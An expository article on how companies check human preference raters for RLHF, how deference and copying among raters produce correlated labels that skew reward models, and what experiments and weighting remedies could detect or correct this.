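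Following the prejudice can also be stable, because a well-informed worker who expects everyone else to follow it does best by following it too. Della Penna and Reid give the example of a professor who has teaching assistants grade the same exams separately and rewards them for agreeing. If each assistant expects the others to favor neat handwriting, each has a reason to favor it even without seeing the others' grades, so locking first labels does not prevent this problem.

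The theorem shows only that a shared prejudice can persist, and Della Penna and Reid called for experiments to find out whether raters will adopt one. They also show that a small set of trusted labels solves the problem. Prejudiced workers will contradict these labels, and the company can then identify other prejudiced workers by how often they agree with those already caught. This works only if the people who supplied the trusted labels don't share the prejudice, and a question of taste may have no trusted label.

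### Hidden test items

A company can get that outside evidence by mixing in items whose answers it already knows, without telling raters which ones they are. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that such items need clear answers and should look like ordinary ones. If people split evenly on a test item, a "wrong" answer doesn't show how carefully someone read it. Raters who can spot the test items can take care over them and rush the rest.

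Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to select items, taking the pairs on which its prediction is furthest from 50%. Among the top tenth of pairs by this measure, the model matched the human label over 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they examined. They suggest having experts check the selected pairs.

They then tested 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Some of the test items came from this method, and others openly told people which option to select. For each kind, the researchers compared people who got every test item right with people who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on ordinary items when the test items came from the reward model, so those test items were better at identifying careful raters. The experiment doesn't show that the test items made anyone more careful.

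A company needs a few dozen to a hundred such items, because raters may learn to recognize a small set and warn each other. A pass mark also gives raters a reason to do just enough to pass. In their theoretical analysis, Liu, Cai and colleagues find that extra test items help much less than ordinary statistics would predict, because a rater who can count on passing reduces her effort.

Choosing items with a reward model is a risky way to test raters for bias. If the model has learned to score long answers higher, its most confident predictions may be for pairs in which the longer answer won, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. The company should add pairs in which the tempting choice is wrong, such as a long, polished answer with an obvious factual error. Even then, clear items can't reveal much about deference, because raters are most tempted to defer when the choice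 is close.

### Checks by experts and senior workers

An expert can instead judge a random sample of each rater's ordinary work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyzes a simple version, in which a company sometimes pays people according to their agreement with a trusted evaluator and otherwise pays them regardless of their answers. It shows that this gives stronger incentives than many schemes that compare people with one another, and needs fewer trusted evaluations. Paying for agreement with an expert makes sense when raters are checking a drug dose or a clause in a policy, but when they are choosing the funnier of two jokes, it rewards them for predicting the expert's sense of humor.

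Expert checks also reveal surprisingly little about close choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges an item carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. She agrees with the expert with probability

(1 + c̄η) / 2

Here c̄ measures how strongly careful raters and the expert tend to prefer the same answer. It is 0 if every choice is a toss-up and 1 if they always agree. Suppose that for every pair, careful raters and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing the same particular answer. Then c̄ = 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items agrees 56.4% of the time. The company would need thousands of checks to tell these two raters apart.

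Real datasets contain some clearer pairs, but Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, even under generous assumptions, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 items per rater for three of the four datasets they examined. They point out that a company with enough experts to do this could have the experts do the labeling.

Using senior workers as reviewers is cheaper. *Crowd Guilds*, by Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, reports a two-week experiment with 300 workers. Workers one level up reviewed a random sample of each person's tasks, with names hidden on both sides, and these reviews determined promotions. Workers' average review scores had a correlation of 0.36 with their accuracy on tasks with known answers. In a control group, where reviews had no consequences, the correlation was 0.18, though chance could explain the difference. Workers' approval rates on Amazon Mechanical Turk didn't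 predict accuracy.

Anonymous reviews by slightly senior colleagues therefore contain some information, but a correlation of 0.36 is a weak basis for dismissing anyone. One worker suspected reviewers of being harsh to prove they deserved their own level. Workers who want a promotion still have a reason to learn what reviewers at the next level like.

### Hidden repeats

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving raters some of the same items twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. This doesn't penalize unusual tastes, since it compares each rater only with herself. In their model, the two labels match with probability

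1/2 + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes her mind. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful matches herself 95% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items does so 86% of the time. This gap of nine percentage points is much easier to detect than the 1.6 points from expert checks. They also find that, with many checks, pay that rises steadily with a rater's score works better than a single bonus for passing a threshold.

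Checking whether raters give the same answer when an item is repeated detects random guessing but not deference. It assumes that careless raters choose at random, but a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either is perfectly consistent, as is one who has learned exactly what the team lead likes. Paying for consistency might even encourage raters to adopt simple rules. Raters may also remember an item, so it is better to leave some days between the two showings.

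A consistent rater may also have misunderstood the question. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check, even if the company meant something else. Asking raters to explain a few of their choices might reveal the misunderstanding.

### Peer prediction

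Peer prediction schemes also compare raters with one another, but they set the payments so that honest labels pay best when everyone else is honest. Faltings and colleagues tested one called the Peer Truth Serum. It pays for a match, but divides the payment by how common the answer is:

bonus for matching on answer *a* = c / R(a)

Here c is a constant and R(a) is the share of earlier labels that chose *a*. In the example where the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, honest raters choose it 62% of the time. If c is five cents, a match on the longer answer pays 8.1 cents and a match on the shorter one pays 13.2 cents. A rater who judges the shorter answer better can now expect 5.9 cents for saying so and 4.5 cents for choosing the longer one. If she judges the longer answer better, she can still expect more for saying so, 5.3 cents against 4.5 cents for choosing the shorter one.

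In the experiment, workers counted the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Telling workers that such images had an average of 60 devices raised the mean error from about 1 to about 6. Faltings and colleagues report that the Peer Truth Serum corrected this bias, but workers could still earn more if they all agreed to report the same rare answer.

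Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that raters typically do not get the highest expected pay when they all report honestly. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, found that people noticed this in an experiment with an earlier scheme. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and reported which, and the payment depended on the other players' reports. Under one payment rule, honest players would earn an average of $0.91, while players who all reported the same candy every time would earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the candy.

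Most players settled on uninformative reports when these paid better. Changing the rule to make such reports unattractive stopped this but didn't make players honest. Yet most people were consistently honest when their pay didn't depend on peer prediction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, concludes that peer prediction made things worse in this experiment. Faltings and colleagues object that the experiment was a repeated game requiring no real effort, unlike normal crowdwork. But many raters work with the same colleagues for months and can talk to them, which should make coordination easier.

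*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to pairwise comparisons. If a rater says that A beats B, a third answer C should beat B more often than it beats A. She therefore gets a bonus or a penalty depending on what two colleagues say about those other pairs. If everyone always chooses the first answer, the bonus and penalty cancel out. But length also puts A, B and C in a consistent order, so raters who all favor long answers would still do well, as one would expect from Della Penna and Reid's theorem.

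A scoring scheme can encourage honesty and still be poor at telling good raters from bad ones. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that researchers have focused on incentives and neglected whether the payments reflect the quality of the work. A company that uses the scores to decide which raters to keep needs a scheme that both encourages honesty and measures quality well.

| Method | What it rewards | What it can miss |
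|---|---|---|
| Agreement with colleagues | The common answer | A shared bias |
| Hidden test items | Care on clear cases | Deference on close ones |
| Expert checks | Matching the expert | Raters who predict the expert's taste |
| Hidden repeats | Consistency | A simple rule applied every time |
| Peer prediction | Honesty, if others are honest | Coordination or a shared bias |

For questions of taste, it is probably best to pay raters a flat rate, regardless of how often they agree with others, and to repeat some questions to find raters who answer at random. Test items and expert checks work better for questions of fact and company policy.

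### Agreement produced by filtering

A company can also create agreement after the raters have finished. Suppose five people choose between two answers, and the company keeps the three most similar labels. At least three of the five labels must match, so the three it keeps are always unanimous, even if every rater flipped a coin.

The effect is weaker on a longer scale but doesn't disappear. The following figures assume that raters choose every option at random with equal probability.

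| Result | Three labels, no filtering | Three most similar of five |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, all three identical | 25% | 100% |
| Five options, all three identical | 4% | 29% |
| Five options, all three within one point | 23% | 89% |

On a five-point scale, either the bottom three options or the top three must contain at least three of any five labels. The three most similar labels therefore never differ by more than two points, so a rule that discards items when those three differ by more than that would never discard any.

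An auditor should ask for agreement figures from before the filtering. If the company has already deleted the labels it filtered out, it can collect one new label for each item in a sample and compare these with the labels it kept. If the raters were choosing at random between two options, the new label would match the "unanimous" choice only half the time.

### A randomized test of influence

None of these scores shows whether raters influence one another, but an experiment can. Two raters first label each comparison separately, and the tool locks their labels. The company selects comparisons on which a junior and a senior rater disagree, then randomly decides what else the junior rater sees when each comparison comes back to her with her own first label.

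| Group | What she sees about the other label |
|---|---|
| No label | Nothing |
| Peer label | "Another rater chose B" |
| Seniority cue | "A senior rater chose B" |

She can then keep her label or switch. The difference in switch rates between the first two groups measures the effect of learning that someone disagrees. The difference between the last two measures the effect of rank, because the hidden or displayed label always comes from a senior rater and only the wording changes.

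The company must select the disputed comparisons before assigning them to groups. If the group with no label included comparisons on which everyone agreed, its items would be easier, and raters would switch less for that reason alone. The tool should also show raters some labels that agree with their own, or they will learn that the other label always contradicts theirs. The analysis should exclude these agreeing labels. Raters' pay shouldn't depend on whether they switch.

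A study of language models shows how much the group that sees no label matters. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after seeing each other's verdicts and reasons. On 280 pieces of code, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 43% to about 94%. It rose to 84% when the models took a second careful look without any information about the others, so the second look alone reproduced about 80% of the increase.

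The models also changed between 10% and 12% of their verdicts in every condition. The other verdicts mainly affected the direction of the changes. When Shu showed the models random verdicts, about 90% of their changes went toward the invented majority. A company that counted every change on every item could miss an effect like this. In the test above, each switch moves a rater to the other person's choice, whether or not she has seen it, so comparing the groups does capture direction.

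People may change their judgments less often than these models do. The medical referees in Teplitskiy's small control group did, but a company can't know how often its own raters change their judgments without measuring it.

On questions with known answers, the company can also check whether switching helps by counting how often raters switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If the seniority cue increases both equally, raters are deferring to the title whether or not the label is correct.

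### How much raters change without influence

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. PRISM had 683 cases in which the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person saw an AI system answer "Hello" with the same routine greeting three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

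For PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful prompts were, the corresponding figure was 36%. That overstates the problem, because it includes pairs of similar prompts that differed in how harmful they were. When the researchers judged two prompts to mean the same thing, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

These figures make it unwise to assume that raters left alone would hardly ever switch their preference labels. They don't translate directly into a switch rate, though, because someone whose score for an answer falls from 80 to 60 may still prefer it to the alternative.

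The inconsistency also does not simply average out. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A company that uses hidden repeats to decide which raters to keep may therefore change its measurements of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

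### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose raters switch 10% of the time when they see no label and 15% when they see a colleague's. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons, where p₁ and p₂ are the two switch rates. Here that is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 680.

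A higher baseline makes the same difference harder to detect. Distinguishing a 30% switching rate from a 25% rate takes about 1,250 comparisons per group. Rank may have a smaller effect than disagreement. If a seniority cue raises switching only from 15% to 18%, each group needs about 2,400 comparisons. But if raters switch half the time after seeing a colleague's label and 10% of the time otherwise, around 20 comparisons per group would be enough to detect the effect.

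The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but some people switch much more readily than others. If the company assigns each rater to one group and she judges *m* comparisons, it should multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between switches by the same rater. With 20 comparisons per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the 680 comparisons become about 1,330. Three groups would then need about 4,000 disputed comparisons and 200 raters. If raters disagreed as often as those who worked on InstructGPT, the company would have to collect two labels on nearly 15,000 pairs to find that many disputes. A large operation may already have them.

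Assigning each comparison to a condition separately, so that every rater experiences all three conditions, usually allows a smaller sample because each rater is compared with herself. But a rater who has just seen ten labels from senior raters may have learned what they like, and may apply it to comparisons where she sees no label. Assigning each rater to only one condition avoids most of this problem, as long as raters don't discuss the test with one another.

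### Comparing teams

The experiment covers only influence through the tool. Raters also learn from chat rooms, team meetings and the quality reviewer who sends their work back. To look for influence from these sources, the company can secretly give the same comparisons to several teams and record only each rater's first label for each comparison.

If two members of the same team agree 78% of the time and members of different teams agree 70% of the time, the cause may be a persuasive team lead, or the teams may have recruited different kinds of people or received different training. The company can separate these explanations by assigning new raters to teams at random. If newcomers agree equally with their own team and other teams in the first week, but agree more with their own after two months, they probably learned the difference on the job. They may have learned it from good advice as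 well as from deference, so someone should read the items on which the teams have come to disagree.

The same approach works for quality reviewers. The company assigns raters to reviewers at random and has the reviewers label a separate set of items without showing raters those labels. It then checks whether each rater's first labels on the same items move toward her own reviewer's labels over time.

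If every team has learned the same habit from the same client, agreement will be as high across teams as within them, so the company can't detect the habit by comparing the two. It then needs first labels from people who have never worked for that client or read its feedback.

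## Training a reward model on ratings that are not independent

A company may find that its raters influence one another and still not know whether this harms the system it is training. The reward model can become too confident if several labels rest on one person's judgment but are treated as separate pieces of evidence. It can also learn the wrong preferences if the people others follow have unusual ones, which then replace the preferences raters would have expressed alone.

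### Five raters who count as fewer than two

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would carry the same information as a group whose errors are correlated. For *n* raters it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging *n* independent judgments divides the variance of their error by *n*. If the raters' errors are correlated, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if one rater's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from survey sampling, and the statistician Leslie Kish set it out in a 1965 textbook.

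Five raters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent raters. The correlation would be that high if each of them followed the same lead's ruling on a random 71% of items and judged the rest alone, assuming the lead is as accurate as they are (0.71² is about 0.5). In the earlier example, where two juniors copied half of a senior's labels, the three count as about 1.6.

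However many raters the company adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula around to find how many raters it takes to match n₀ independent ones:

n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between raters, it takes nine raters to match five independent ones and 36 to match eight, and no number of raters can match ten.

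Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same idea to a workforce of 1,000 raters who work in clusters of 200. If the correlation within each cluster is 0.1, the 1,000 raters count as about 48 independent raters. They chose 0.1 as an illustration, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how strongly errors correlate among language models that act as judges. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for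 independent judges with the same accuracy.

Human labels did better in the same study, but ten of them still counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. Raters can make some of the same mistakes without influencing one another, because some items mislead most people who read them. A company that calculates ρ should therefore do so separately for first labels and for labels that raters gave after seeing one another's, and attribute only the difference to influence.

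The effective number also depends on what the labels are for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, studied 32 models on similar tasks. The models' effective number was about two when measured by how often they matched a single correct answer. They were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels when measured by how closely the spread of their answers matched the spread among people. Li and colleagues estimate that adding similar models without limit would raise the human-label range only to between 2.4 and 4.0, because averaging removes the models' separate errors but not the ones they share.

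### What copied labels do to the training loss

A reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. If *k* of the *n* labels on a pair favor answer A, and *d* is the model's score for A minus its score for B, the usual loss for that pair under the Bradley-Terry formula is

−[k × log σ(d) + (n − k) × log σ(−d)]

Suppose one rater chooses response A over response B and four colleagues copy her. The loss then contains the same term five times, so this pair has five times the weight of a pair that only one person judged. Because the labels are unanimous, the loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Only the other pairs in the data and the limits engineers place on training keep the gap from growing further.

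Five matching labels are weaker evidence when some raters copied another. Consider a case where five raters all prefer answer A to answer B, each rater's own judgment is right 70% of the time, and both answers were equally likely to be better before the ratings. If all five judged separately, the odds in favor of A are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four copied the fifth, the odds are 7 to 3.

A company can avoid the extra weight by combining the labels on each pair into a single training example, but the labels will still agree too often. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer A in a given pair. Five raters who judge separately will all agree about 9% of the time and all choose B 1% of the time. If they follow a common ruling as often as in the example above, and the lead is as likely as anyone else to prefer A, they will all agree 47% of the time and all choose B 15% of the time.

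Over many such pairs, A still gets 60% of the labels, so a reward model that generalizes well might recover from this. But a model that fits each pair closely would learn many large gaps in the wrong direction. In a related problem, correlated comparisons from the same ranking made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

Dependent labels can also make a company too sure that one AI system is better than another. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two systems, one that matched human raters and one that had some of its answers scrambled. They drew the ratings from real datasets, including one in which the same people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 labels when they ignored the batches and 2,500 when they kept each batch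 and its raters together. Raters don't have to copy one another for this to happen, because each rater's habits affect all the labels she gives.

### When counting votes picks the wrong label

Suppose three raters choose B and two choose A, and each rater is right 70% of the time. If all five judged separately, the odds are 7 to 3 that B is right. But if two of the three who chose B copied the third, only three judgments are independent, two for A and one for B, and the odds are 7 to 3 that A is right. A majority vote would still pick B, and so would any method that weights raters by accuracy alone, since all five are equally accurate.

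*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents methods for combining judges' labels that allow for dependence between the judges. The methods use the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighboring magnets affect each other's direction. In the paper's version, each pair of judges has a number that is positive if the two tend to vote the same way and negative if they tend to vote differently.

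In one of their examples, three AI judges vote 0 or 1. The first and third are similar because they share training data and prompts, and the second behaves differently. On one item they vote 0, 1 and 1. A method that uses the exact rate at which each judge votes 1 for each correct label, but assumes that they vote independently, calculates a 96.8% probability that the correct label is 1. The true probability is 3.8%, because the second and third judges almost never both vote 1 when the correct label is 1. Multiplying their separate rates doesn't account for this.

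The example is rather contrived. That combination of votes would appear on only about one item in 400, and the two similar judges vote 1 much more often when the correct label is 0. But the new methods also did better on real tasks with six language models as judges:

| Task | Simple majority | Majority weighted by accuracy | Best method that models dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
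| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which every judge is better than chance, yet nearly all of them give the same wrong answer on a fixed share of items. A method that assumes independence keeps making those errors however many judges it has. A method that models the dependence can eventually eliminate them, but only because, in this case, judges agree this strongly only when a particular one of the two labels is correct. If they agreed this strongly equally often for both labels, the strength of their agreement would not indicate which label was correct.

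These methods would be hard to apply directly to human raters. The researchers had all six judges label at least 1,000 items for each task, but a rating operation may have thousands of raters and only three labels per pair of responses, so two raters will usually have no items in common. A company could still estimate one correlation for raters on the same team and another for raters on different teams. If it recorded who had seen whose label, it doesn't need to infer who copied whom from the votes alone.

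### Noise shrinks a preference and deference can reverse it

Correlation between ratings doesn't by itself change which answer raters choose on average. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and some raters copy a randomly chosen colleague, A still gets 60% of the labels over many such pairs. The average changes when raters follow a group whose preferences differ from their own.

Suppose that 60% of raters would prefer A to B if they judged alone. A reward model fitted to their labels would score A above B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If raters click the wrong button on a random 20% of labels, A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% and the gap to 0.24. The model still scores A higher, as it would at any error rate below half. If instead nobody misclicks but half the raters copy seniors who choose A only 20% of the time, A's share is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%. The gap is then −0.41, so the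 model scores B higher.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive a general rule for raters under strain that also covers deference:

share choosing A = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share without influence, *f* is the fraction of labels subject to influence, and δ is how much influence changes the probability of choosing A. In the example, *f* is 0.5 and δ is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the share falls by 20 percentage points. The preference reverses once more than a quarter of the raters copy the seniors.

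In this formula, correlation does not change f × δ and only makes the share harder to estimate. More labels make the estimate more precise but do not move it back toward 60%. With 100 independent labels, a 95% interval for A's share would run from about 30% to 50%. With 10,000, it would run from 39% to 41%, and the company would be almost certain of the wrong preference.

The next stage of training can enlarge the error. In an idealized version of that stage, the assistant's new probability of giving an answer is its earlier probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from earlier behavior. The last column below assumes that A and B are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, and that λ is 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration.

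| How raters label | Share choosing A | Reward gap | Assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges alone | 60% | 0.41 | 84% |
| Random slips on 20% of labels | 56% | 0.24 | 72% |
| Half copy seniors who rarely choose A | 40% | −0.41 | 16% |

A small shift can also matter if it recurs. Moving the share from 50% to 53% changes the gap by only 0.12, but if the seniors like long answers, the same shift will appear in thousands of pairs, and the reward model can learn to score length itself. Random mistakes follow no such pattern, but they can still do harm. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that ordinary training fits wrong labels in proportion to how common they are.

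### A test set with the same shift

Companies usually check a reward model on labels they have held back from training. If the same raters produced those labels in the same way, the held-back labels contain the same shift. In the example, 60% of them favor B, so a model that prefers B predicts 60% of the labels correctly and a model that prefers A predicts 40%. The company would therefore keep the model that prefers B, even though most raters would have chosen A on their own.

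Leaving some raters out of the training data, as InstructGPT's developers did, wouldn't reveal this shift if the left-out raters had followed the same leads. Reporting agreement among raters wouldn't reveal it either, because copying raises agreement.

Schroeder and colleagues showed workers suggestions from GPT-4, which inflated the model's measured score in this way and made the labels look more certain. Without the suggestions, only 8% of the tags GPT-4 chose were applied by all five workers. That rose to 38% when the tool highlighted those tags in advance. Expertise may not prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. The model's measured accuracy also rose.

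To find the shift, a company needs test labels from people who labeled without seeing anyone else's labels and who preferably have never worked with the same leads.

### Training on first labels

The simplest remedy is to train on locked first labels. This reduces both the false confidence and the shift, but it doesn't remove the effect of what raters have already learned about their lead's taste. It also discards good corrections, such as those that raters in the pasta example made after checking a table of boiling points. For questions of fact, it makes sense to train on the revised label if the rater cited evidence for the change.

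### Keeping the disagreement

Many developers reduce several labels to the majority's choice before training, which makes a 3–2 split look the same as a unanimous vote. They can instead train on the share of raters who chose each answer. If 60% chose one answer, the loss for that pair is lowest when that answer's reward is 0.41 higher than the other's, so training on the pair doesn't push the gap beyond that.

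In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In the samples of these disagreements that they read, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Errors in an answer played a part in only 14% of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

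Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models failed to recognize these divided pairs, even when trained on every label. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether trained on majority votes or on all the labels. A standard model gives each answer a single score, and two nearly equal scores could mean that everyone finds the answers equally good or that half of the raters strongly prefer one and half the other.

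The researchers therefore trained models that predict an average score and how much raters' opinions vary around it. These models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices as well as the standard models did. The improvement is modest, but it could let a developer set aside some divisive pairs or treat them differently.

Keeping the distribution of ratings preserves only the disagreement that raters record. If deference has already turned a 60–40 preference for A into a 60–40 preference for B, the model will accurately learn the reversed split.

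### Deciding whom to trust

A reward model can also learn something about each rater. *PEBS* (2026) notes that people use a 0–100 scale differently, so a model trained on pooled scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person. Adjusting for each rater's use of the scale would correct this, but a rater can use the scale consistently and still be copying someone else.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward gap between A and B by a trust value for each rater, so rater *k* prefers A with probability σ(α_k × (r_A − r_B)). The method learns the trust values along with the rewards. It relies on a rater's labels when the trust value is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. The method worked well on simulated control tasks, and in synthetic tests it found the right direction about 99% of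 the time when most raters were reliable.

That condition is essential because reversing both every reward and every trust value fits the labels equally well. Suppose seven raters in ten always choose the longer answer to please their lead, while the other three judge for themselves and usually choose the shorter one. The method would probably give the seven high trust values and reverse the labels of the three. For questions of taste, reversing a sincere label makes no sense even if the rater is in the minority.

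Leaving out suspicious labels has a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues propose dropping labels that conflict with those on similar examples, which may remove random slips but could also remove labels from the few raters who didn't copy. An automated tool the researchers used flagged 4% of the labels in one human-rated dataset and 48% in another. If 48% of the labels were wrong, that dataset would be almost useless, so the tool probably mistook many differences of opinion for errors.

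### Weighting labels and adding raters

A company that knows the correlation ρ within a group of n raters can give each of the group's labels a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For five raters with a correlation of 0.5, each label counts as a third of a label. If everyone in the data belongs to such a group, this weighting corrects the model's confidence but leaves A's share at 40%.

The shift shrinks only if copied labels get less weight than independent ones. In the example, counting each copier's label as a third of another rater's would raise A's share to 50%, and ignoring the copiers' labels would restore the original 60%. But a company that can identify the copiers this precisely probably has their first labels and could use those instead.

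Weighting also can't add information the group never had. Kohli tried standard ways of weighting the nine AI judges, and the best stable one closed at most 11% of the gap between their actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Balasubramanian and colleagues got larger improvements by modeling how judges' votes depend on one another, which the methods Kohli tested mostly don't do. One correlation-based weighting that Kohli tried closed about 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

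The number of raters needed per item depends on what the company wants to measure. Korn and Welty simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels using real ratings of toxicity, safety and similar qualities. They found that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. But rating more items was generally better for checking a model against the majority's answer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating each document once gave more consistent results than rating half as many documents twice.

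These studies are about evaluating AI systems. A reward model may need a different balance because it can combine evidence from similar pairs. Pandita and colleagues found that accounting for raters' habits across items increases both the number of raters needed per item and the total budget.

The company's choice of additional raters also matters. In small panels of AI judges, Li and colleagues replaced one or two judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became slightly more accurate because the stronger judges had been making the same mistakes. Similarly, a human rater from a different supplier might add more than another experienced member of the same team.

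| Remedy | Does it reduce false confidence? | Does it correct a shifted preference? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on first labels | Yes | Yes, unless raters already anticipate their lead's choice | Locked first labels |
| Keep label distributions | Yes, if raters judged separately | No | Several labels per pair |
| Model each rater's reliability | Partly | Only if most raters are free of the influence | Rater codes and many labels from each person |
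| Weight by dependence | Yes | Partly, if independent labels remain | Records of teams and of who saw what |
| Add raters | Only if they are independent | Only if enough of them are free of the influence | A larger budget |

### An experiment with three reward models

Switch rates can show that raters influence one another, but not whether that influence changes a reward model. To find out, a company could train three reward models on labels for the same pairs of answers and vary only what the raters could see.

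The company randomly assigns teams of raters to three conditions, with at least six teams in each so that one persuasive lead can't decide the result. Every rater gives a first label, which the tool locks. The pair then comes back for a final label:

| Condition | What the rater sees before her final label |
|---|---|
| Blind | Her own first label |
| Labels shown | Her own first label and two colleagues' labels |
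| Names shown | The same, with the colleagues' names and job titles |

The colleagues' labels should be identical in the last two conditions, so that any difference between the two conditions comes from the names and titles. The company can collect these labels beforehand from people all the teams know.

Engineers then train a reward model on the final labels from each condition, using the same starting model, settings and number of labels. They repeat the training several times because chance can make the resulting models differ. They also retrain with each team left out in turn to see whether the result depends on any one team.

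All three models take the same test, on new pairs that fresh raters have judged blind. These raters should never have worked with the leads. Two measures are useful: the share of labels that a model predicts correctly, and the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the rater chose. On a pair where 60% of fresh raters prefer A, the results would be:

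| Model's probability that a rater prefers A | Labels predicted correctly | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.98 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.75 |

Log loss detects the 90% model's overconfidence, which the share of correct predictions misses. But log loss alone would make the 40% model look better, even though that model has the preference backwards. The company should also test each model on held-back labels from its own condition. If a model does well on those and badly on the fresh labels, an ordinary test, which uses only held-back labels, would have missed the problem.

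A further check is to train another model on the first labels from the two influenced conditions. If it does worse than the model from the blind condition, the raters probably learned during the project what their colleagues prefer and began to choose it in advance.

Suppose two reward models differ by two percentage points in accuracy, and on 10% of the fresh labels only one of them is right. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 2,000 labels if each comes from a different pair. Five labels on each of 400 pairs would detect it less reliably, because the models' mistakes on a pair affect all five. If the company trains on 10,000 pairs with three raters per condition, tests on 2,000 pairs with five raters each, and allows four minutes per label, the labeling takes about 6,700 hours, not counting the second looks. With 1,000 raters, as many as worked on HelpSteer2, that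 is less than seven hours each.

Blind labels are the right standard if the company wants to know what raters prefer on their own. For questions of fact, it should also test the models on pairs whose correct answers have been established independently. The model trained with names shown might do best on those pairs, if junior raters rightly followed colleagues who knew more, but worst on pairs that depend on taste. That result would support showing colleagues' expertise only for questions of fact.
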